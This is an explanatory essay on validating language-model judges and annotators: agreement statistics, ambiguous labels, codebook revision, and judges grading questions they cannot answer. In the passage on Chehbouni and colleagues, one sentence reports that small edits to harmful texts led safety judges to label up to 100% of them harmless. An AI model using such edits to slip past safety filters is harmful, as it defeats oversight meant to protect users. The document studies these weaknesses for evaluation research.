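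Pita proposes three questions for care. The model answers each with yes or no and a quotation from the text. Does the text refer to suffering or vulnerability? Is the welfare of a sentient being at stake, and not just a negative feeling? Does the writer take an evaluative stance towards the suffering? The table applies these questions to three invented comments.

| Comment | Suffering | Welfare at stake | Stance | Care |
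|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They left the dogs chained up without water. Cruel." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The crash injured six passengers." | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Agony for the fans as United lose again. Shameful." | yes | no | yes | no |

A model that goes by vocabulary could label all three as care because of "cruel", "injured" and "agony".

The last step is the rule that combines the answers. Pita suggests a logistic regression, which gives each answer a weight and adds them up:

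log-odds of care = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

Each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the researcher chooses the weights that best reproduce a set of human labels. If b₀ is −10 and the other weights are 4, a comment with three yeses has an 88% probability of being care and a comment with two has 12%, which is close to what the theory requires. If the fit instead gives −2 for b₀, 4 for suffering and 0 for the other two questions, the crash report also has an 88% probability of being care. The researcher can see from the weights that the label depends only on suffering, so she revises the questions and fits the rule again.

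This is easier to inspect than a single label, but the weights are hard to interpret. A weight of zero on stance could mean that the human annotators ignored stance, that the model answered the question badly, or that the sample contains almost no reports of suffering without a stance. Pita recognises a version of this problem and says that a mismatch with the human labels can count against the annotators only if the components are justified on independent grounds.

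The model can also take a shortcut within a question, such as answering yes to the third whenever a word like "shameful" appears. Asking for a quotation doesn't prevent this, since a model may choose its answer first and find a quotation afterwards. Pita makes the same objection to prompts that ask a model to reason step by step. In defence of the smaller questions, a model can answer them from the text, and a person can check a quotation in seconds.

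The three questions also omit a requirement in Pita's own account of care, that a case be distinct from fairness, loyalty and authority. A comment calling it a disgrace that nurses work until they collapse while managers collect bonuses gets three yeses, though its complaint may be mainly about fairness. A fourth question could easily be added, but the omission shows that a researcher can state every step of the process and still specify the wrong construct.

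Pita reports no data on the method and leaves the demonstration to a forthcoming paper on moral foundations. The article cites Matz and colleagues as a sign that splitting a judgment helps. They had ChatGPT rate each transcript on thirteen indicators, such as humour and flirtation, and a regression on those ratings explained about twice as much of the variance in outcomes as ChatGPT's direct prediction. But the direct prediction's correlation of 0.12 amounts to 1.4% of the variance, so the regression still explained very little. Matz and colleagues also took the indicators from ChatGPT's own explanations, whereas Pita's method requires components from a theory.

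Most human annotators would fail the same standard, because they read a codebook and return a label without giving a quotation or stating a rule. Pita suggests that a trained person can explain the grounds for a label, and that the person used those grounds to choose it. I see no way to establish the second claim from the explanation alone, since a person can also make one up afterwards.

The requirement is more useful for improving a codebook, whoever does the labelling. If people and the model both answer the three questions about care, the researcher can see which question they disagree on.

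### Changing the text to see whether the label follows

A researcher can also look for shortcuts by editing a text and checking whether the label changes when it should. This doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges this way on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, which should leave the verdict the same, while others exaggerated the claim, which should change it. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, because using a model would have meant testing models against themselves.

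Chen and colleagues calculate two scores:

S = share of edits that should not matter after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of edits that should matter after which the verdict changes

A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of zero, so stability alone cannot establish validity. The seven judges had an S of 0.945 and an R of 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. R was low partly because of the study's design. The researchers asked for graded scores and chose cutoffs that kept S at 0.90 or above, and cutoffs that make verdicts stable also make real changes harder to register.

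The judges were better at noticing exaggerations that widen what a claim covers than those that make it sound more certain. If the claim is that a drug may lower blood pressure in older men, extending it to all adults widens it, and dropping the "may" makes it sound more certain. R was 12 percentage points higher for the widening edits, and all seven judges showed a difference in that direction.

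Chen and colleagues also tested how well human labels can be reproduced without judging content. Simple predictors that used only the surface form of the answers matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-bench, so a judge could get a good part of its agreement score from form alone. This doesn't prove that the voters were superficial, because a longer or better organised answer may really be better.

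### The same judge on different benchmarks

An agreement score also depends on how one calculates it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-bench, the judges' raw agreement with the human votes was between 79% and 85%, while their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement.

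The correction for chance, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the drop, can explain only a small part of it. With three equally common verdicts, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa seems to include. If the three verdicts are again equally common, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%, close to what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included, both for GPT-4 and for pairs of human voters. The modest kappas therefore reflect disagreement among the voters as much as the quality of the judges.

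Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of the 21 judges on MT-bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. The MT-bench ranks mean little by themselves, since the kappas of the 5th and 18th judges differ by only 0.06. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Judges that are almost equally good at predicting which answer people prefer can therefore differ greatly in how well they recognise the correct one, so a developer who validates a judge on preferences learns little about how well it checks facts.

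The study also shows that a judge can be reliable without being valid. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pairs repeatedly, its verdicts were almost identical, with a reliability of 0.992. Yet it strongly favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69% of the time even though each pair was shown in both orders. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at a temperature of 0, which makes repeated answers similar by design. They also turned off or limited the reasoning of models that normally think before answering, so those models might do better in ordinary use.

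Agreement varies even more across a wider range of tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets unrelated to JudgeBench. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on a test of whether answers follow instructions, 0.58 on an adversarial version of that test, and −0.24 (worse than chance) on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. The average over the datasets with categorical labels was 0.28.

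Some of those tasks are also hard for people, but that explains only part of the variation. On one set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.05, while individual annotators reached 0.58 against the pooled human judgment. On graded scales, all 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, though they call this speculative. If they are right, switching from expert to crowd labels could raise a model's score because the labels got worse. These models are older than most of Norman's, but the newer judges also varied widely across benchmarks.

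### What the human labels rest on

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions four assumptions behind the use of model judges: that models can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, can work at scale, and save money.

Researchers often validate model judges against SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for fluency and other qualities. The human annotators were given a definition of fluency that covered the quality of individual sentences, and they rated five summaries side by side on a scale of 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three studies in which models rated the fluency of the same summaries. One used a different definition and a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The third gave no definition. The resulting correlations are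 between answers to different instructions, so it is unclear what a high correlation would prove.

On capability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues in which models replaced the criteria in the prompt with their own interpretations and mixed up qualities such as fluency and relevance. They say researchers often check whether a judge's explanations sound coherent but seldom check whether those explanations describe how it reached the verdict. On scale, they point out that developers now use judges throughout training and as safety filters, where mistakes can spread. In one experiment they cite, small changes to harmful texts led safety judges to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. Judges may also share errors with the models they grade.

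The fourth objection compares model judges with Mechanical Turk. Researchers once praised it as cheap and scalable, but then saw data quality decline and began to worry about workers' pay. Chehbouni and colleagues also object that crowd workers lose income and that models use energy. These are reasons to hesitate before using a model judge, but they have little bearing on whether its labels are correct.

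Researchers have long validated the work of research assistants by having two of them label the same texts and reporting how often they agree. If agreement can't show that a model measures the construct, it can't show that the assistants do either, and it would be unfair to require proof only for the model.

Agreement does prove something when there is separate evidence that the human labels are good. For a yes-or-no label, let h be the share of human labels that are correct and a the share on which the model agrees with them. As long as h and a add up to more than 1, the model's accuracy m must lie within these limits:

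h + a − 1 ≤ m ≤ 1 − |h − a|

If the human labels are 95% correct and the model agrees with 90% of them, the model is between 85% and 95% correct, even if it used a shortcut. If the human labels are only 70% correct, the same agreement means the model is between 60% and 80% correct. The agreement score doesn't measure how accurate the human labels are, so that has to be established another way, such as from a known outcome, items with provably correct answers, or experts who check the labels against the definition.

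The limits hold only for texts like those in the sample. A researcher who wants to know how many comments in one archive express care may accept a shortcut that gets 95% of them right, as long as the errors aren't correlated with group membership. To use the model on next year's comments or on another platform, she needs to know whether the shortcut will still work.

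## What if people read the instruction differently from one another?

Measuring the accuracy of human labels requires assuming that each text has one correct label, but some texts have more than one. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who must decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory towards a person or a group. Two raters can disagree here without either making a mistake. An American may answer no because they know the word as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes because they know it as a slur from the Second World War.

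People also disagree for other reasons. An annotator may make an error, such as skipping a sentence or clicking the wrong box. Or the instruction may be vague about where to draw the line. Nobody misunderstands "William is useless before his first coffee", but people may differ on whether such mild mockery is derogatory. With "Cheesehead", the raters lack the context to settle on one meaning, and Guerdan and colleagues use the word "ambiguous" only for this kind of missing information. Here, ambiguity also includes vague boundaries, because they too leave an item with more than one defensible label.

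Extra annotators will usually outvote someone who makes an error, but they can't resolve an ambiguity. For the coffee sentence, the researcher has to decide whether mild mockery counts. For "Cheesehead", she could tell the annotators where the sentence appeared, or state whose usage matters.

### What a majority vote hides

Researchers usually ask several people for one label each and keep the most common answer. Suppose ten people label the Cheesehead sentence and seven answer no. The recorded label is "no" whether those seven know only the football meaning and the other three know only the slur, or all ten know both meanings and seven chose no because they would rather not accuse anybody.

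Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking each rater for a response set, which is every label that the rater thinks could reasonably apply. If each rater knows only one meaning, 30% of the response sets will contain "yes", compared with 100% if every rater knows both meanings.

A little algebra shows what the forced answers leave out. Let p be the share of raters who choose yes when they may give only one answer. Let β be the probability that a rater who chose no would have included yes in her response set. The share of response sets that contain yes is then

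q = p + β(1 − p)

With p at 0.3, q is 0.30 if β is 0, 0.51 if β is 0.3, and 1 if β is 1. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half the raters could reasonably call derogatory would keep the Cheesehead sentence if β is 0 and remove it in the other two cases. The forced answers determine p but not β. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that one can recover response sets from forced answers only if the task tells raters what to do when several labels fit. A "maybe" option would meet this condition, provided the instruction reserves it for items where both yes and no are reasonable.

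Response sets also let whoever uses the labels decide how to treat ambiguous cases. The moderator of a children's website may want to remove every comment that someone could take as an insult, while a historian counting insults in old newspapers may want only the clear ones. If raters must choose a single label, their own preferences decide the ambiguous cases for both users.

The Cheesehead example shows a limit of this method. An American who has never heard of the slur will select only "no", even if she is allowed to choose several labels. Response sets reveal only the ambiguity a rater can see, so the researcher still needs raters who differ in what they know. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing several labels may also take raters more effort, and it may therefore cost more.

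### Which judge looks best

Forced answers can also lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose 100 comments include 20 that are clearly toxic, 60 that clearly aren't, and 20 for which both answers are defensible. Forced to choose, the human raters call those last 20 "not toxic". Judge A does the same, and judge B calls them "toxic". If both judges are right about the other 80 comments, A agrees with the raters on all 100 and B on only 80. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic should choose B, since A would let 20 such comments through.

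Guerdan and colleagues looked for this effect in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. The tasks covered properties such as relevance, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity. For each measure of agreement, they selected the highest-scoring judge and tested how well it decided which outputs to suppress and estimated what share of outputs had the property. Judges selected for their agreement on forced answers performed as much as 31% worse than those selected for their agreement on response sets.

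In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the forced human answers and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers measured the judges against response sets, Mistral Small was the best of the eight, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. On the fluency of news summaries, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing a judge by that measure would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

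However, the human raters in these datasets had given only forced answers, not response sets. Guerdan and colleagues questioned the models in both ways, ten times per item, to measure β for each model. For people, they simulated the response sets using a range of β values taken from the models. The results therefore show that rankings change if people resolve ambiguity in certain ways, but not that people do resolve it in those ways. The models' own β values differed a lot, from about 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task.

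The simulations also suggest two ways to use existing forced answers. One is to compare the judge's full spread of answers with the human spread instead of comparing majority labels. Choosing judges by the best such measure worked almost as well as using response sets until β for the human raters reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The other is to have people label a small sample with both forced answers and response sets, then estimate β from it. With 100 such items, the choice of judge was nearly as good as with complete response sets.

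### Fourteen studies, labelled again

Nakamura and colleagues gathered real disagreements on a larger scale. They took 13 studies from three leading political science journals and added one on climate security as a deliberately hard case. They chose one yes-or-no question and 100 random texts from each study. The three authors then labelled all 1,400 texts without discussing them, because discussion would have given them information the models lacked.

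The table shows how much the coders disagreed. The last column follows from the published rate of agreement between pairs of coders, because when three coders split two to one on a text, one pair agrees and two pairs disagree.

| Question: is the text about, or an example of… | Krippendorff's alpha | Texts that divided the coders (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.87 | 2 |
| Taxes | 0.75 | 10 |
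| Fiscal policy | 0.73 | 18 |
| Finance | 0.64 | 21 |
| Moral rhetoric | 0.46 | 23 |
| Climate security | 0.43 | 19 |
| Gun control | 0.41 | 42 |
| Western dysfunction | 0.39 | 17 |
| Fund allocation | 0.38 | 22 |
| Commercial issues | 0.37 | 15 |
| The art of rulership | 0.36 | 37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | 0.27 | 54 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | 0.22 | 45 |
| Emotive rhetoric | −0.02 | 70 |

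The models agreed more with the coders on tasks where the coders agreed more with one another. In the seven tasks where the coders' alpha was above 0.4, it averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the coders. In the other seven tasks, the coders' alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The models also tended to disagree more with one another about texts that had divided the coders, though they still mostly agreed. Nakamura and colleagues measure this disagreement with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered yes. The result is 0 when all the models agree and close to 0.5 when they split 7 to 6. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts on which the coders were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. A split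 of 11 to 2 would give 0.26.

Crowd workers tended to disagree about the same texts. Each of the 165 workers saw 20 texts from one task, half chosen because the models agreed on them and half because they didn't. On the same scale, the workers' disagreement was 0.14 higher for texts the models disagreed on and 0.10 higher for texts the three coders disagreed on.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from the texts and the coding rules rather than from one type of annotator. One of their results suggests that some of it is also simple error. When two coders disagreed about a text, the models matched the third coder about two thirds of the time. There were only two possible labels, so matching the third coder meant matching the majority. If both labels had been equally defensible and everybody had picked one at random, the figure would have been a half. In some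 of these splits, two coders had probably read the text carefully and the other had made a mistake, although the models and the majority may also have shared a bias.

### Should the human label take precedence?

Nakamura and colleagues reject researchers' usual assumption that when a model and a person disagree, the model is wrong. They see little reason to prefer attentive human coders on label quality alone if models agree with people as often as people agree with each other, and both struggle with the same texts.

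How far this result generalizes depends on the human coders. They were trained in political science but not in the 14 tasks, and they did no practice round. Nakamura and colleagues say that a trained team would probably have agreed more, and that they did not compare models with trained experts. Training can matter a great deal. Tai and Li describe a codebook for statements about European Council summits, which separates politicians who claim credit from those who share it or shift blame. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

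The higher figure doesn't prove that the trained team's labels were more valid. Coders who discuss hard cases develop conventions, and some of these never get written into the codebook. Neither a model nor another researcher repeating the study can follow a convention that nobody wrote down. But if the conventions reflect what the study was meant to measure, the trained team's labels are better, and a researcher would be wrong to treat a model's labels as equally valid.

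Low human agreement also makes the comparison easy for a model to pass. On emotive rhetoric, the coders split on 70 of 100 texts, and three people tossing coins would have split on about 75. Matching the coders as well as they match each other is therefore no evidence that a model understands emotive rhetoric. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions, and only three of the 14 tasks exceed that threshold.

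Alpha is a crude guide here, though. The questions on gun control and Western dysfunction have almost the same alpha, but the coders disagreed on 42 texts for gun control and only 17 for Western dysfunction. Like kappa, alpha falls more with each disagreement when one label is rare, as it is for Western dysfunction. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a label is rare and there are only 100 texts, changing one label can move alpha considerably.

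A model can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make a different kind of error. Suppose two people each mislabel a random 10% of texts, while a model mislabels every text about one ethnic group, and those texts make up 10% of the total. Each person agrees with the other, and with the model, on 82% of the texts, but only the model's labels would mislead a study of that group. The finding that models and people struggle with many of the same texts makes such an extreme case unlikely, but a milder one is still possible.

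Nakamura and colleagues checked their own labels against the original annotators' in three of the studies and against subject specialists' in two. They found no systematic sign that these people disagreed with the team's coders more than the coders disagreed with one another. But in one of the three studies, on adversaries' domestic politics, the coders had split on 54 texts, so the original annotators could disagree with them quite often without exceeding that level. The evidence gives good reason not to treat one untrained coder's label as the truth, but much weaker reason to doubt labels from a trained team.

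### Do models and people find the same items hard?

If the same items were hard for models and people, a researcher could use disagreement among models to find the items that need human attention. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap than Nakamura and colleagues did. It used 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, which three experts and five crowd workers had scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, scored the same summaries.

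A harsh rater or a poor summary can produce low scores without making the summary hard to judge. Cong and colleagues therefore fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing that separates these influences:

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

Here θᵢ is the quality of summary i, ρᵣ is the severity of rater r, δ_d is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension d (fluency, for example), and τ_c is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next score up. The fitted model predicts a score for each rater, and "residual hardness" is the average distance between the predictions and the actual scores. If the model predicts a 4 from each of four raters and they give 5, 4, 3 and 2, the residual hardness is (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.

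Cong and colleagues fitted the model once to the human scores and once to the language models' scores. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness. When they used only the three experts and the seven largest language models, the correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness.

How much the language models and people differed depended on what they were judging. Cong and colleagues called a score hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. By this definition, consistency was hard for the language models on 75% of the summaries and for people on 51%, while coherence was hard for the language models on 35% and for people on 57%. The two groups barely differed on fluency and relevance.

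The low correlation for hardness may be partly due to noise, because each hardness value draws on only eight scores, while each summary's human quality estimate draws on 32 (from eight raters on four dimensions). A summary can also count as hard when the raters agree. The statistical model gives each summary a single quality value, so a well-written summary full of false claims will score higher than predicted on fluency and lower on consistency, which makes it hard on both dimensions. Cong and colleagues accept that residual hardness can reflect a poor fit of the model as well as disagreement.

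The two studies are partly compatible. Nakamura and colleagues compared average disagreement for two groups of texts, and averages can differ clearly even when the correlation for individual items is weak. They also asked yes-or-no questions and included much stronger models. The safest reading is that disagreement among models will reveal some of the ambiguous items and miss many others. If people read only the items on which models disagree, they won't find those others.

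### Repairing the codebook

A better instruction removes some ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with the question about an adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat texts that mixed several subjects. When the three coders labelled the same texts again, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Part of that rise could come from experience, since the coders had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. But the language models had no memory of the first round, and most of the recent ones also agreed more with the coders, with several reaching agreement between 0.54 and 0.64. The new wording must therefore have helped, although Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instruction.

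Telling annotators to answer no whenever they are unsure would also raise agreement, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that it could make the labels less valid.

Before revising a codebook, a researcher has to know which disagreements it caused. Tai and Li propose an audit for this. A model labels a development sample, and the researcher looks for categories with low scores or a large gap between precision and recall. On the reports of political violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.46 for government attacks on civilians, so it was usually right when it used the label but missed more than half of the cases. The researcher then identifies which categories the model confuses with each other, reads five to ten of the affected documents alongside the codebook, and decides what went wrong.

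| What the researcher finds | Source of the error | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the reference label | The model | Leaves the codebook alone |
| The rule clearly supports the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels | The reference labels | Records the problem |
| The rule is incomplete, unclear or contradictory, and the existing definition shows how to fix it | The codebook | Rewrites the entry |
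| Only a new criterion would settle the matter | The concept itself | Records it as a substantive question |

She rewrites an entry only if the same defect appears in most of the documents she has read. She then tests the original codebook and each revision on texts she didn't use to diagnose the defects. Tai and Li report that revisions to the Pakistani and European summit codebooks reduced the errors they targeted. Only some of the benefits carried over to a second model, Gemma.

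The audit relies on someone's judgment that a rule is "clear", and another reader might disagree. It also tests a revised instruction against the old reference labels, even though the audit may show that some of those labels are faulty. Testing against them makes sense if the aim is to recover what the original coders meant.

An instruction often has no settled original meaning to recover. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for grading the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. Some added a criterion when they saw an unexpected kind of failure, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and it means that a person's first and last grades may follow different standards. A developer who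 checks a judge against those grades could mark the judge wrong for not following a standard the person has since abandoned, so she should regrade the early items once the criteria have settled.

### Reporting a range

Some texts stay ambiguous under the best codebook anyone can write. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 1,000 speeches appeal to emotion. She finds that 250 clearly do, 650 clearly don't, and 100 could go either way. If none of the ambiguous speeches count, the share is 25%. If all of them count, it is 35%. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting this range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds:

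(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ ≤ share ≤ (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Yᵢ + Aᵢ]

N is the number of texts, Aᵢ is 1 if text i is ambiguous and 0 if it isn't, and Yᵢ is the text's yes-or-no label. The lower limit counts every ambiguous text as a no, and the upper limit counts them all as yes.

Unlike a confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty from studying only a sample, these bounds don't narrow as the sample grows. With a million speeches and the same proportion of ambiguous ones, the range would still be ten points wide, because the uncertainty is about what the question means.

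Nobody can check a million speeches for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample. Suppose a researcher has a smaller collection of 1,000 speeches, and the models disagree about 80 of them. She reads 200 chosen at random and finds that 20 are ambiguous, but the models disagreed about only 16 of those 200. The models' count was 4 too low in a fifth of the collection, which suggests that it is 20 too low overall, so her corrected estimate is 80 + 20 = 100 ambiguous speeches. This correction works even if models and people often find different texts hard, but the more they differ, the less precise the estimate is.

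The basic formula assumes that the labels of the unambiguous texts are correct. If 45 of the 650 "clear" negatives were actually positive, the range should have been 29.5% to 39.5%. The range can also be too narrow if the researcher overlooks an ambiguous text, whereas treating a clear text as ambiguous only widens it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend counting a text as ambiguous unless the researcher can rule out every other reasonable label.

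The same reasoning applies to a model's accuracy score. Suppose a model matches the recorded label on 80% of items, and 10% of items are ambiguous, so that either label would be acceptable. The model's true score is 80% if it matched the recorded label on all the ambiguous items, and 90% if it missed them all. The 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues includes bounds of this kind, which become much narrower when the researcher knows which items are ambiguous, not just how many. In their simulation, scores based on a single correct label were too low, and the error grew with the share of ambiguous items.

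When many texts are ambiguous, the bounds may be too wide to be useful. If a researcher treated every text that divided the coders as ambiguous, the range for emotive rhetoric would be 70 points wide. Even narrow bounds can make a valid comparison look impossible. Suppose a year later 280 of 1,000 speeches clearly appeal to emotion and 100 are again ambiguous. The new range, 28% to 38%, overlaps heavily with the old one. But a researcher who treats the ambiguous speeches the same way in both years will find a rise of three points, whether she counts all of them or none.

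## Where do model judges go wrong when they grade other models?

A judge that grades another model's answer has to interpret a rubric and often has to know whether the answer is right, and it can fail at either. Developers can remove some of these errors by asking the judge again or adding more judges, but not the errors that all the judges make. The model they are grading may make those errors too.

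### From a rubric to a verdict

A common prompt for comparing two answers, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), leaves much of the decision to the judge. The judge must consider the six qualities Zheng and colleagues listed, from helpfulness to level of detail, and ignore the order and length of the answers, then write a short explanation and choose A, B, or C for a tie. The prompt doesn't weight these qualities, so if one answer is more accurate and the other more detailed, the judge decides which matters more. A judge grading a single answer must also decide how good it has to be to pass.

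A more exact rubric can still produce verdicts that the developer didn't intend. Suppose she wants to catch misinformation about medicines and tells the judge to fail any answer with a false claim about the drug in the question. A user asks about ibuprofen, and the chatbot describes paracetamol instead. A judge that follows the rule's purpose would fail this answer, but one that applies the rule literally may describe it as useless and still pass it, because it contains no false claim about ibuprofen.

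The developer can add a rule about answers on the wrong drug, but she has to think of the case first. Until she does, a literal judge will pass every such answer, so her count of failures will be too low however many answers she tests. Literal judging can also make the count too high. Under a rule against naming doses, a literal judge would fail a chatbot for repeating a dose the user had mentioned.

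### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's ratings on the stated criteria explained its overall verdict. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 hard questions that people had put to chatbots. For each pair of answers, the judge rated which was better on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion mattered and gave an overall verdict, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

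The researchers turned all six ratings into numbers from 1 to 5 and predicted the overall verdict from the other five:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the verdict on comparison i, the f's are the ratings on the five criteria, the β's are the weights that fit best, and εᵢ is what the ratings fail to explain. The share of the variation in verdicts that the ratings explain is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

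where ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō the average one. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the ratings, in case a judge combined the criteria in a more complicated way, and kept the better result. The table shows the share that remained unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
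| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These percentages don't measure how many verdicts were wrong, because the instruction let the judge weigh the criteria differently for each question, and a single equation cannot capture that. For example, a judge might decide by correctness alone on questions about code and by style alone on requests for poems. If each kind makes up half of the questions, and the judge's ratings for correctness and style are unrelated and vary equally, the equation will explain only half of the variation in the verdicts, even though every verdict follows from the ratings.

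That defence works only if the judge distinguishes between the criteria, and these judges mostly didn't. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria was above 0.93. If individual ratings were that closely related, the judge in the example would leave less than 4% of the variation unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation could also come from the researchers recording "no preference" whenever their program could not extract a rating.

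Model judges rated conciseness separately, but those ratings had little influence on their verdicts. A developer who put conciseness in the rubric because she wanted shorter answers would get a ranking that hardly rewards brevity.

Arena-Hard Auto ranks models by estimating each one's strength from its wins and losses. After that step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. But some of the increase in explained variation is legitimate, because a ranking pools hundreds of verdicts on each model and random noise largely cancels out. A consistent preference for something outside the rubric does not cancel out, so a very stable ranking can still favor models for the wrong reasons.

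All of these judges are far behind the best models of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current judges. A developer can repeat the test on her own judge without any human labels.

### Grading a question the judge can't answer

A judge can follow the rubric faithfully and still not know which answer is correct. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied correctness separately from style. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-bench, with reference answers written by GPT-4. They found that 15 of those answers were wrong or badly reasoned, and corrected them before using them.

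Six models answered all 200 questions, and three human experts marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer itself. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts, as Cohen's kappa.

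| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own answer as reference | Could not answer, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

One of the questions, for example, asks for the 2023 expense on a two-year telephone lease that began on 1 April and cost $21,000 in total. The lease costs $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. A judge that counts a full year will get $10,500, approve an answer with the same mistake and reject the correct one.

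The low agreement on questions that a judge can't answer came mainly from the judge's lack of knowledge, since expert reference answers restored most of the agreement. Such questions are presumably harder for anybody to grade, but with the references the judges could compare two answers well enough. Even the small Qwen model could grade better with an expert reference than GPT-4o could without one.

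A reference answer helped the judges even when a model had written it, as long as it was correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 when they were given human-written references, 0.61 when they were given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified, and 0.46 when they had no reference. Deliberately wrong references lowered it to 0.21.

Newer judges can answer more of these questions, so they should fail on fewer. But a benchmark that separates the best models has to contain questions that some of them get wrong, and a judge of similar ability will probably get many of those wrong too.

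### When a reference answer helps

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested what information a judge needs. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on good items and on bad ones, so guessing scores 0.5. The judge scored 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 with a reference answer instead. The last score slightly overstates the judge's ability, because a correct answer often repeats the reference and is then easy to recognise.

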